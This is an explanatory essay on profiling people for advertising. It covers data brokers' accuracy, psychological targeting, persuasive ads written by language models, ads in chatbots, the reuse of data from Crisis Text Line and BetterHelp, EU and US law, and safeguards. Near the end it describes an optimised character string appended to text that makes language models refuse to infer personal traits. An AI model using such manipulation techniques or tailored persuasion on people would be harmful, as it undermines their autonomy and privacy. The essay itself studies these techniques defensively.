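Advertisers usually combine a broker's list with software that picks the websites and data sources for a campaign. Neumann and colleagues asked six companies that run such software to show a charity's ad to Australian men aged 25 to 54. On average, 59% of the ads reached the right audience, which is 2.2 times the rate expected by chance, and the companies ranged from 40% to 72%. But the data and software cost money. Dividing the prices in the study by these success rates gives the cost of reaching the men the charity wanted.

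| | Banner ad | Video ad |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ads, no targeting | $1.67 | $11.98 |
| 1,000 ads, with targeting | $4.20 | $18.90 |
| 1,000 ads seen by the right men, no targeting | $6.30 | $45.21 |
| 1,000 ads seen by the right men, with targeting | $7.12 | $32.03 |

Targeting paid for expensive video ads and lost money on cheap banners.

These tests date from 2016, and browsers such as Firefox and Safari have since phased out the tracking cookies that the brokers relied on. Newer audits have also found poor results. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2023), in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, tested five brokers' lists of people who make decisions about computer purchases at work, who are hard to find by chance. The lists did no better than random advertising. Two of the brokers sold records of about 24 million named people with job titles and email addresses, but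 the job or the location was wrong for most. Matching names to web browsers added more errors.

The advertising technology firm Adlook counted 35% of ad views as eligible for both the "Women" and the "Men" segment, according to Decision Marketing's *Outdated demographics 'waste budget and hit privacy'*. Bizcommunity's *Digital footprints not as reliable as believed, warns new marketing study* gives the sample as 151,032 views and reports that when Adlook asked people about themselves in survey banners, the segments were no more accurate than the whole sample. Adlook has a commercial interest in the result, but the overlap alone casts doubt on the segments' accuracy. Even if every viewer had at least one correct gender label, at most 74% of the labels could be right, unless couples who share a device account for many of the double entries.

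### Who gets profiled, and who gets profiled correctly

Demand for these labels is still high. In slides for *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker cite an industry survey in which 76% of firms bought data on age and 61% bought data on gender.

The errors are more common for some groups than others. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 brokers and found that people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile, and more likely to have a correct one. Differences between brokers explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Wealthier people own more devices and spend more time online, so every broker has more data about them. In *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski (2022) found a similar gap in North Carolina, where the credit company Experian's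 records were less complete and less accurate for younger people, ethnic minorities and residents of poorer areas.

In their slides, Neumann and Tucker call privacy a rich person's concern and suggest that poorer people may suffer more from wrong data than from accurate data. This is a useful corrective, though a person can suffer from both. Segments inferred from text are probably also less accurate for people who write only a few reviews, because the program has little to work with.

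### Whether tailoring by personality sells more

Labeling customers correctly is worth money only if they respond better to messages made for their group. The best-known evidence concerns personality. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people.

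The researchers inferred personality from Facebook Likes, not from text. An earlier project had collected Likes and personality questionnaire answers from millions of users, so they could identify the Likes typical of extraverts and of introverts. Advertisers could not target introverts directly on Facebook, but they could target people who liked "Stargate", a science fiction series popular with introverts.

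In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women ads written for either extraverts or introverts. About 15 in every 100,000 women bought something when the ad matched their inferred personality, compared with 10 when it did not. That is 54% more, but the campaign produced only 390 purchases among the 3.1 million women it reached. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching raised installations by 31%, and almost all of the increase came from people who prefer the familiar to the new. In the third, a puzzle game replaced its usual ad about "intense action" with one for introverts about winding down after a hard day. Installations rose from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached.

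Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's software could have produced these results. An advertiser chooses an audience, but Facebook decides which people in it see each ad and tries to pick those most likely to respond. The people who saw the matching ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the other one.

Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, call this divergent delivery and show that it affects the tests that Meta and Google offer advertisers. Suppose two ads are equally persuasive, and that keen shoppers buy 3 items per 1,000 views and everyone else buys 1. If the software shows the first ad to an audience with 60% keen shoppers and the second to one with 30%, the first will sell 2.2 items per 1,000 views and the second 1.6. The first ad seems 38% better only because a larger share of its audience were keen shoppers.

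In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues agreed that ad-delivery software like Facebook's can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought it unlikely to explain their pattern of results. They had already shown that the effects remained after adjusting for age. But Facebook's software uses far more than age, and outsiders cannot see what else it uses. The campaigns did not randomly assign users to ads, which would have shown whether the software explained the results.

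This matters less to advertisers who only want to know which ad will do better on a particular platform. Braun and Schwartz advise them to keep using the platform's tests, because the same software will choose the viewers next time. The retailer did make more sales, but the campaigns cannot show that messages suited to introverts persuade them.

Later evidence points against it. In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined 41 studies and found that online data predict only about 5% of the variation in personality, and that tailored messages barely change behaviour. Once they accounted for flaws in the studies, the effect of the whole process was close to zero. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues had expected stronger effects from a person's full online history, because their campaigns used a single Like per person, but the 5% figure makes that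 hope look unfounded. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, a program that splits people into more and less extraverted would be right about 57% of the time. In the shoe shop, labels that accurate would sell 371 pairs, fewer than the single general ad.

Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, seem to contradict this. Their review of 53 experiments found personalised ads generally more persuasive than generic ones. But the review covers all kinds of personalisation, and the gains it reports are in attitudes and intentions. They attribute the effect to how relevant people found the ad. A shoe ad can be relevant because someone was just looking for shoes, without any guess about their character.

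### Messages written by language models

Writing a different ad for each group used to be expensive, but language models have made it almost free. In four studies with 1,788 participants, messages that ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles were more influential than untailored ones (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*).

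Other experiments suggest that writing well helps models more than knowing the reader does. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) first showed 400 people ads tailored to personality, written by either a model or human experts. Participants preferred the model's ads 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. The researchers then had the model and the experts write ads for a general audience, using standard persuasion techniques such as appeals to authority or to what other people do. This time, 800 participants chose the model's ads 59.1% of the time. Participants only chose between two ads shown side by side, so the results do not show how many would have bought anything.

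Meguellati and colleagues also review experiments on political and other persuasion, with mixed results. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 changed people's attitudes but that personalisation added little to a good general message. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4 about as persuasive as political campaign professionals, again with limited gains from matching the message to the reader. But in a debating experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponent in roughly two thirds of trials when it had demographic facts about that person. The model has several turns to use such facts in a debate but only one in an advertisement.

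### The case for targeting

Marketers argue that segmentation spares people ads they don't care about. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. For some of them, the extension replaced the ads Facebook had chosen with the same number of ads chosen for other people, which suited the viewer less well.

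People clicked on far fewer of the mismatched ads. In the long run they also spent 13% less time on Facebook, which supports the claim that irrelevant ads make a service worse to use. But the amount of money they wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks did not change. The extension hid 82% of the ads for other participants, who spent only 6% more time on the site, so ads of any kind seem to bother people less than marketers and their critics assume.

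The experiment removed all of Facebook's targeting at once, including whatever it infers from clicks, Likes and visits to other websites, so it cannot show how much age or gender contributed. An advertiser could keep some of the benefit through contextual targeting, which matches an ad to the page instead of the reader, such as by advertising running shoes in a running magazine. In the 2023 audit of computer buyers, the advertiser would have found more of the right people by using the subject of the page, or demographic details that readers had given the publisher, than by buying any of the five lists.

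### Advertising in conversations with chatbots

Contextual and personal targeting are harder to separate when ads are based on a private conversation instead of a web page. In October 2025 Meta announced that, from 16 December, it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation or ethnic origin to choose ads, and it left out the EU, the UK and South Korea at first.

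OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT with American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, and the test began in February. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not show conversations to advertisers. At launch, it excluded accounts that it knew or predicted to belong to someone under 18 and kept ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics.

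Both sets of exclusions need software to recognise what they exclude. If a program recognises 95% of conversations about health, it misses 500,000 of every 10 million such conversations. Many conversations that reveal a bad moment, such as one about paying the rent after a separation, also fall outside every listed topic.

The exclusion of minors depends on the age model, which did not react when testers said they were 13. Writing style is no better guide to age, at least for the language models that Lee tested. When Lee revealed the writers' real ages, the model that had been least accurate and most confident attributed its errors to its own stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations. A fluent explanation of a mistake is therefore no sign that the next guess will be better. Advertising also gives the company a reason to be less cautious, because an adult whom the model mistakes for a teenager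 sees no ads and earns the company nothing.

In a study by Tang and colleagues, which Meguellati and colleagues describe, participants often overlooked personalised ads embedded in a chatbot's replies. When the researchers disclosed the ads, participants trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive. Separating and labelling ads makes them easier to notice, but a clear label can also reduce trust in the company.

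### Misgendering and stereotyped offers

In the shoe shop, one customer in five gets an ad meant for the other gender. For most people this is a minor annoyance, but for a trans woman who keeps seeing men's products, it repeats an insult she may face all day. The errors are also seldom spread evenly. The language model that guessed gender from ChatGPT histories failed to identify half of the women, so a shop that relied on it would send men's ads to half of its female customers. Correct guesses can also do harm, such as when an ad on a shared screen reveals a pregnancy or gender identity that someone has not told their family about.

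Segmenting customers by stereotype also produces data that seem to confirm the stereotype. If a shop shows power tools only to customers labelled as men, only those customers can click on them, and its records will make women seem uninterested in tools. The shop can correct this by regularly showing a random share of customers products from outside their segment, which loses a few sales but reveals interests the shop would otherwise miss. Language models add stereotypes of their own. Lee cites Islam (2026), who found that models write systematically different persuasive messages depending on the reader's demographic group.

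### Who never sees the job

Showing a shoe ad to the wrong people wastes money. When the ad is for a job or a flat, the people it misses lose an opportunity, and they cannot complain because they never saw the ad.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) describes how Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed that Facebook's software delivered job and housing ads unequally by gender and race, even when the advertiser had targeted everyone equally. A later study found that differences in qualifications did not explain the gaps in job ads. The US Department of Justice sued Meta, which agreed in 2022 to a system that adjusts who sees such ads. The system began with housing ads in January 2023 and later covered job and credit ads.

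Auditors find this kind of bias by running two ads, such as one recruiting lorry drivers and one recruiting nurses, at the same time and targeting the same audience with both. Factors that affect both ads equally, such as who is online, cancel out, so a difference in who sees each ad suggests that the platform's software caused it.

The auditors often have to guess who saw the ads, and wrong guesses make the gap look smaller, as they do in audits of depression detectors. If women make up 30% of the people who see the driving job and 70% of those who see the nursing job, an auditor using gender labels that are 80% accurate would measure 38% and 62%. Imana and colleagues show that in small samples this shrinkage can hide the bias completely, and they propose a correction that works if the auditor knows the labels' error rate. Meta's own system has a similar weakness because it estimates viewers'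 race from their surnames and addresses, and Meta's description of it does not explicitly account for the errors.

### Different prices

Sellers can also charge segments different prices, which economists call price discrimination. This can help people with little money, as student discounts do, but students have to prove that they are students. A shop that guessed its customers' ages from their reviews would mistake many young people for older ones and charge them the full price, and they wouldn't know why.

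Prices can also come to depend on customers' origin. If people who write in one dialect tend to accept higher prices, software that detects this pattern will charge them more.

Users of free services give attention instead of money, and differences in how much they give can be measured. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that ads made up about 13% of what their participants saw in the main Facebook feed. Lasting differences between people accounted for 67% of the daily variation in this share, which was related to age and political affiliation. They interpret this as price discrimination, with ads taking the place of money. Facebook could produce this pattern without using age directly if its software learns who tolerates more ads.

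### Selling to people at a bad moment

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues saw that their method could be used to help people or to exploit them. A health service could offer self-help material to anxious people who show early signs of depression. A casino could advertise to people whose personality suggests they are prone to problem gambling. Both would rely on the same kind of inference. If a lender or gambling company obtained the results of a program that detects distress for a crisis service, it could use them just as well.

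Low accuracy does little to protect vulnerable people from targeted ads, because a detector far too unreliable to justify a phone call from a counsellor could still be accurate enough for a casino. A suicide-prevention service has to weigh false alarms heavily, because a needless police visit can hurt someone. For an advertiser, a false alarm wastes one ad, which costs less than half a cent at $4.20 per 1,000 banner ads. If a casino earned an average of 42 cents from each vulnerable gambler who saw its ad, it would make money whenever more than one viewer in a hundred was vulnerable.

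## Reuse of the data, legal limits and safeguards

To reach people in distress, a casino needs their text or labels that someone else has inferred from it. People write much of the most revealing text to ask for help. Running the same messages through the same model can help a counsellor decide whom to answer first, an advertiser decide when to sell, an insurer estimate a customer's costs, or an employer reject an applicant. Critics of Samaritans Radar warned that it could also help stalkers target people when they are vulnerable.

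### A helpline's messages

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of its board, describes in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) how the charity came to use the messages for more and more purposes.

The charity had to store messages because counsellors hand conversations over to each other and texters may return days later. It then used old conversations to train new counsellors. When too many people texted at once, software ranked their opening messages so that those in most physical danger got an answer first, although boyd says the signals could be biased. Later the charity let approved academics study conversations from which it had removed identifying details. Each new use had a good reason and the terms of service allowed it, but boyd never believed anyone in crisis would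 read the terms.

The founder then proposed selling companies training based on what the charity had learned, and the board let the founder set up a separate business, Loris.ai, in which the charity kept a significant share. Loris got controlled access to the scrubbed conversations under an agreement like the one for academics. It used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in chats, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The board had always refused to sell the data outright, and boyd recalls that the data was what insurers really wanted.

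After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) objected that no amount of scrubbing could justify making money from such conversations. It pointed out that in 2016 the charity's website had ruled out commercial use with the words "Never ever ever". EPIC had earlier supported sharing scrubbed data with academics, so it was objecting to the commercial purpose. Within days, Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* announced that the charity had stopped sharing data with Loris and had asked it to delete what it had. boyd had voted for Loris, hoping that better-trained people would reduce the need for a helpline, but would not do so again.

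Reierson (2024) raised the issues of consent and commercial use in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*. Trujillo (2025), writing as the charity's chief executive, replied in *Response From Crisis Text Line to "Commentary on 'Protecting User Privacy'"* that Loris accessed no data after early 2020 and that the charity made no money from the arrangement. Trujillo discloses having worked for an investor in Loris. Neither EPIC nor the charity reports that anyone identified a texter.

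Zaman and Garimella found that names are easier to scrub from text than traits such as gender and country. This matters more for a company that holds both the conversation and the account than for one that cannot link the conversation to a person.

### A therapy questionnaire

BetterHelp, an online counselling company, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. It promised to keep the answers private. In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of giving email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Criteo and Pinterest for advertising.

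BetterHelp told Facebook which email addresses belonged to people who had been in therapy before, and had Facebook find similar people to advertise to. The FTC says this brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. Facebook and the other companies that received the information could also use it for their own research and advertising, because BetterHelp had not limited how they used it.

The company ran separate services for teenagers, Christians and LGBTQ people. An email address on the customer list for its Pride Counseling service would therefore suggest something about the customer's sexuality or gender identity, even without any analysis of their writing.

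The FTC finalized its order in July 2023, requiring BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million in refunds, stop sharing health data for advertising, tell the other companies to delete what they had received, and limit how long it kept personal data. At the $60 to $90 a week the FTC gives as BetterHelp's prices, the payment would cover about two to three months of counselling for 10,000 customers. Healthcare Dive quotes BetterHelp calling the sharing "industry-standard practice", which, if true, is more a reason for wider rules than an excuse.

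### Facebook's research on teenagers' moods

In 2017 The Australian reported on a Facebook document about young people's emotions, prepared for an advertiser. According to The Conversation, the analysis covered 6.4 million students and young workers and claimed to recognise when they felt "stressed", "defeated", "useless" or "a failure".

Facebook's *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) called the story misleading. The company said it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the research was an analysis of anonymous, aggregated data and that nobody had used it to target ads. It also admitted that the work had skipped its review process.

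Former Facebook executive Sarah Wynn-Williams contradicted this in 2025, telling a US Senate committee that emotional targeting was widespread while she worked there and drew on posts, deleted posts, photos and private conversations (*Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams*, 2025). She cites a patent application for inferring personality from users' messages, but the application doesn't show that the company used the method.

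Senator Charles Grassley (2025), who chaired the committee, published stronger evidence in a letter to Meta. In messages between Facebook staff about their response to the article, one executive asked whether it was true that the company could not confirm that it didn't target people by insecurity or mood. The deputy privacy chief replied, "That's correct, unfortunately." The exchange doesn't prove that advertisers could select insecure teenagers.

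Both accounts could be partly true. If unhappy teenagers click more often on ads for diet products, Facebook's ad-delivery software will show them more of these ads, even if no advertiser targets unhappy teenagers and no database lists them as unhappy.

### Cases from 2026

In July 2026 the FTC sued Hims & Hers, a company that sells treatments online, alleging that it shared customers' health information with Meta and Snap (CBS News, *FTC sues Hims & Hers, alleging it shared people's health data*, 2026). The case is similar to BetterHelp's. Two states joined the suit (Stanciuc, *The FTC is suing Hims & Hers for sharing patients' health data*, 2026), and the company denies the allegations (Levine, *Hims & Hers Sued Over Sharing Health Data With Meta, Snap*, 2026). In a separate case, a judge has agreed to approve a $59.5 million settlement over a menstrual tracking app that shared health data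 with Google (Law360, *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*).

In these cases, customers had given a company their health data directly, or shown interest in a treatment. Chatbots collect more varied text. The Capitol Forum tested DeepAI's free chatbot by claiming to be 12 years old and mentioning subjects such as health, religion and immigration status. It reported that ads targeted users who said such things. This targeting did not require author profiling, because the tester had stated every trait.

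In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten write that more than a million people use ChatGPT to talk about problems such as depression, psychosis and suicidal thoughts. They argue that users experience these conversations as intimate, while chatbot companies depend on collecting and commercialising data.

### When a guess counts as sensitive in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally lets an organisation reuse personal data only for purposes compatible with the original one. Article 9 forbids any processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Some of the traits inferred in author profiling are special category data and others are not.

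| What a program infers | Special category data? |
|---|---|
| Age | No, though children get extra protection |
| Gender | No, but a guess that someone is transgender may reveal health data |
| Dialect | Not by itself, but yes if it reveals ethnic origin |
| Suicide risk | Yes, as health data |

The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 (Case C-184/20) that Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that disclose sensitive information indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to declare their interests. A public body published the declarations online with the names of spouses and partners, and the court held that a partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation by simple deduction.

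In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data, even though customers might be buying for someone else. A company therefore can't avoid Article 9 by arguing that its guesses are only probable or often wrong.

Under this broad reading, almost any long text could be special category data, because a good language model can find hints of ethnic origin, health or religion in it. Every email provider would then need an exception for nearly everything it stores. A narrow reading would let a company avoid the law by inferring what it may not ask. A company that runs a dialect classifier to sort its customers is a much clearer case than one that merely stores their emails, so regulators could reasonably start with such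 companies.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. A leaked draft would have kept the strict protection mainly for data that reveal a sensitive trait directly, which would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. The published proposal dropped this change. It would still add an exception for special category data that remain in the material used to develop or run AI, if the developer tries to keep such data out. It would also narrow the definition of personal data and relax the rules on automated decisions. These changes take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt them.

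With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR bars companies from letting software alone make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A shoe ad would rarely qualify, but European regulators have said that an ad could if it exploits a person's known weakness, for instance when a lender keeps showing costly loans to someone in financial difficulty. A police visit prompted by an alert that nobody reviewed would probably qualify.

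In 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same logic, Article 22 might still apply when a platform passes a suicide-risk score to staff who approve nearly everything.

### Rules on advertising and AI

The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using special category data to profile people for ads, even with their consent. Platforms also may not show profiled ads to users whom they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They may still show any user ads matched to the subject of a page.

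Both bans cover only platforms that publish users' content, and they exempt most small companies. They probably don't cover private conversations with a chatbot, because the chatbot doesn't publish what the user writes.

The EU's AI Act probably does not ban software that infers a person's ethnicity from a transcript, though it could ban software that infers it from a voice message. The Act prohibits sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Someone could argue that writing style is a behaviour too, but the Commission's guidelines on a related ban, on recognising emotions at work and in schools, treat the rhythm of a person's typing as biometric and the words they type as not biometric.

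The AI Act also bans AI, biometric or not, that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation and distorts their behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. This ban could apply to the casino, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm.

### American law

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It doesn't cover what a shop or social network infers. EPIC points out that browsing health websites or buying medicines can reveal a condition, and that HIPAA doesn't protect this information.

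The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its case is easiest to make when a company has broken a promise, as it said BetterHelp had, and harder when a company has promised little. The FTC also has little power over charities, so it could do little about an arrangement like the one with Loris.

Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future physical or mental health, including information that a company derives from non-health data by machine learning. A suicide-risk score calculated from restaurant reviews would therefore be covered. An organisation needs consent to collect or share such data beyond what is needed to fulfil the customer's request, and a signed authorisation to sell them. The law also applies to non-profits, and people can sue over violations.

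Maryland went further and banned targeted advertising to minors and the sale of sensitive data. In 2026, state legislatures considered about 100 bills on chatbots, 16 of which became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). A bill in Congress would extend protections for health and location data to data collected through AI services, as eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reported in June.

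### Protecting minors by profiling everyone

Rules that protect minors can lead a platform to profile all its users, because it must work out who is a minor. In the earlier example, a platform has 200,000 minors among a million users, and its age program recognises 80% of minors but mistakes 20% of adults for minors. If the platform runs the program on all one million users and turns off profiled ads for everyone labelled a minor, it protects 160,000 minors, misses 40,000 and treats 160,000 adults as minors.

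The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. But a rule that applies only when a platform is reasonably certain of someone's age gives platforms a reason to avoid finding out. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, by contrast, recommend checking or estimating age on riskier services.

For advertising, the easiest solution is to stop profiling users of any age and match ads to the page instead. Adults lose very little, and the platform doesn't need to guess anyone's age. This doesn't work for content that is safe for adults but harmful to children. For such content, a credential that confirms only that someone is over 18 reveals less than a selfie or months of chat history. The Commission has released a prototype app that does this, although users still have to prove their age once to the credential's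 issuer.

### Asking for consent

Opt-in consent should prevent people from being profiled without knowing it, though much depends on what they agree to. Crisis Text Line requires texters to accept its privacy policy before they can use the service. Trujillo cites this as a protection, but a person in crisis who must accept a policy to reach a counsellor has little real choice. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and a policy that bundles access to counselling with consent to research would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. The charity has since put a short summary at the top of its terms.

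Separate requests for consent work better in principle. Since November 2025, Apple has required apps to get explicit permission before they share personal data with another company's AI. Healthcare Brew reports that the maker of Ash, a mental health chatbot, responded by naming companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic in a notice with a box to tick. Users can see which companies receive their messages, but not what those companies could infer from them.

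People are poor at predicting what a language model can infer from their writing. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed each of 240 American adults four short comments and asked which of eight traits a language model could infer from them. Each comment gave away one trait. Of the participants, 8% spotted all four traits and 14% missed all four, compared with the 2.6% and 13% expected from random guessing. They did best on location and worst on occupation. People who tick a consent box therefore can't foresee what they are agreeing to.

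A list of inferred traits helps people only if they know it exists. *Social Media Data*, by Singh, Polyzou and colleagues, cites a 2018 survey in which 74% of Facebook users didn't know the company kept a list of their traits and interests for advertisers.

Even when researchers obtain proper consent, others can use their model on people who never agreed. In *The Data Hazards of Mental Health Prediction*, Di Cara and Haworth (2023) study the tweets of volunteers who have also answered mental health questionnaires for years. They suggest sharing such models only with approved researchers, or building models that need information only the user can supply. A model that needs a user's own questionnaire answers would be useless to a stalker. But neither measure stops a stalker from pasting the same tweets into a general chatbot and asking how the writer is feeling.

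A voluntary screening service, of the kind Qntfy proposed starting with, gives people the clearest choice, but it misses everyone who doesn't sign up.

### Letting the program answer "unknown"

A program that can answer "unknown" makes fewer wrong guesses. Whether it also becomes less useful depends on how much its least certain guesses helped. In the earlier shoe shop example, a program guessed the gender of 10,000 customers with 80% accuracy, and tailored ads sold 440 pairs. Suppose it was 90% accurate for the 6,000 customers it was sure about and 65% accurate for the other 4,000. If the shop shows those 4,000 the general ad, which sells to 4% of people, and still shows the rest tailored ads, it sells 442 pairs in total. The number of wrong labels also falls from 2,000 to 600.

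This requires a program that detects when its inferences are uncertain, and most of the models in Lee's test did not. Panda and colleagues found that telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can help.

Letting the program answer "unknown" protects people mainly from wrong guesses. The shop would still hold 5,400 correct guesses about people who never told it their gender. People whose writing is typical of their group would stay exposed, because the program classifies them with high confidence.

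### Asking people instead

Asking people on a form avoids most wrong labels, lets them refuse, and makes them aware that the company wants the information. It also allows answers that a program with two classes cannot give. Golder and colleagues found no other method reliable for ethnicity.

Asking people about themselves works badly when they gain from lying, as when a 13-year-old wants an adult account. It also leaves a record, and someone's own statement that they are gay is more certain than a program's guess and could do more harm if leaked. A company should therefore ask only for what it will use. BetterHelp asked its customers directly, and the harm came from what it did with their answers.

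### Deleting the trait after use

Deleting data limits how much a thief, a court or a new owner of the platform can obtain. A platform that flags 1,000 people a day as at risk of suicide will hold 365,000 flags if it keeps each one for a year, but 30,000 if it deletes them after 30 days.

Deleting a flag achieves less if the platform keeps the posts, because anyone with access can run the program on them again. The platform also needs to delete the posts, or at least move them where the advertising department can't reach them. Crisis Text Line lets people erase their conversations by texting DELETE, but people need to know about this option to use it.

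Data are also hard to take back once another company has them. Crisis Text Line could ask Loris to delete the conversations, and the FTC could make BetterHelp send such requests to Facebook and the others. But if a company has trained a model on the data, deleting the data does not change the model. The FTC has sometimes dealt with this, as in 2022, when it made WW, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms built on data it had illegally collected from children.

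### Keeping safety data away from advertising

Data that a company collects for safety can reach its advertisers, even if the company promises otherwise. Twitter, for example, asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use them for targeting. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million to settle a case over this.

Technical barriers separate risk scores from advertising more reliably than promises do. A platform can store the scores in a separate system that the advertising software cannot read, and log every access. It also has to keep indirect signals out of the advertising software. If that software records that a flagged user clicked on a helpline message, the click reveals the flag.

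Outsiders can test whether data leak into ads without access to the company's systems. They can open pairs of accounts, use them identically except that one in each pair mentions a period of depression, and compare the ads shown to each. If the ads differ consistently, the information has leaked. The Capitol Forum's test of DeepAI was a simple version of this. Such tests can't detect whether a company sells the data to an insurer.

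### Human review

A person who reads a post before anyone acts on it can recognise jokes, song lyrics and quotations. Human review also keeps software from making serious decisions alone, which matters under Article 22. Crisis Text Line's board discussed automating some of the service's conversations, and boyd firmly opposed the idea. Software could support the counsellors but not replace them.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and even the trained annotators of the Dutch forum posts sometimes disagreed. Reviewers who see the score before reading the post may go along with the score. A service could test for this by hiding the score for a random share of posts and comparing reviewers' decisions with and without it.

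Human review also reduces privacy. In the earlier example of a platform with a million users and a detector with 90% specificity, reviewers would read the posts of 99,900 people who were not at risk. If the detector scanned private messages, many of those people might object more to a person reading them than to a program doing so. This is one reason to lower the false alarm rate before adding reviewers.

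### Rewriting text to hide traits

Unlike the other safeguards, rewriting lets the writer act without the organisation that holds the text, but few people do it well. Wang and colleagues told participants which trait each comment gave away and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. A language model failed to infer the trait from 28% of the rewrites. ChatGPT, given a simple instruction to do the same task, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal information, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it found any.

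Participants usually failed to hide personal details because they changed the wrong words. One comment began "MBA felt right" and later mentioned the writer's career. A participant hid the writer's education by replacing "MBA" with "my degree". Another deleted the mention of a career but kept "MBA", which still revealed the education. Careful changes can also fail, as when Rescriber replaced "my wife" with "a family member" and the model still guessed that the writer was married.

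Wang and colleagues found that vaguer wording, more general terms and deletion worked more often than paraphrasing in 124 rewrites. They had chosen the rewrites to include similar numbers of successes and failures, so the comparison shows which methods work better but not how often each would work in ordinary use.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), Yan, Liang and colleagues automated the process with a system called TRACE. One model picks out the words to which it gives the most attention weight when inferring a trait. Another guesses the trait and gives its reasoning step by step. A third then rewrites the words that gave the trait away, and the cycle repeats. On one set of synthetic comments, TRACE cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to about 27%. The table shows how accurately Llama 2, an older Meta model, inferred individual traits.

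| Trait | Original text | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |

Location is easy to hide because the clues are often just a few names of places or dishes. The rewriting also removed most of the evidence of gender, since 53% accuracy is close to random guessing between two options. Accuracy changed least for income.

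Yan and colleagues also tried adding a string of characters to the end of the unchanged text to make a model refuse to answer. This reduced the accuracy of several open models to nearly zero. But the method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so they couldn't optimise it for closed models such as GPT-4o. An attacker can also delete the string, and an older classifier that only counts words can't refuse. The string might even do harm if it made a suicide-risk detector built on the same model refuse to assess a post, which the study didn't test.

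Both studies used mostly invented comments, and none of the writers were in distress. Someone writing to a friend or a helpline is unlikely to run each message through a rewriting program. Rewriting also does not protect old posts that others have already copied, and later models may be able to infer traits from rewritten text that today's models cannot.
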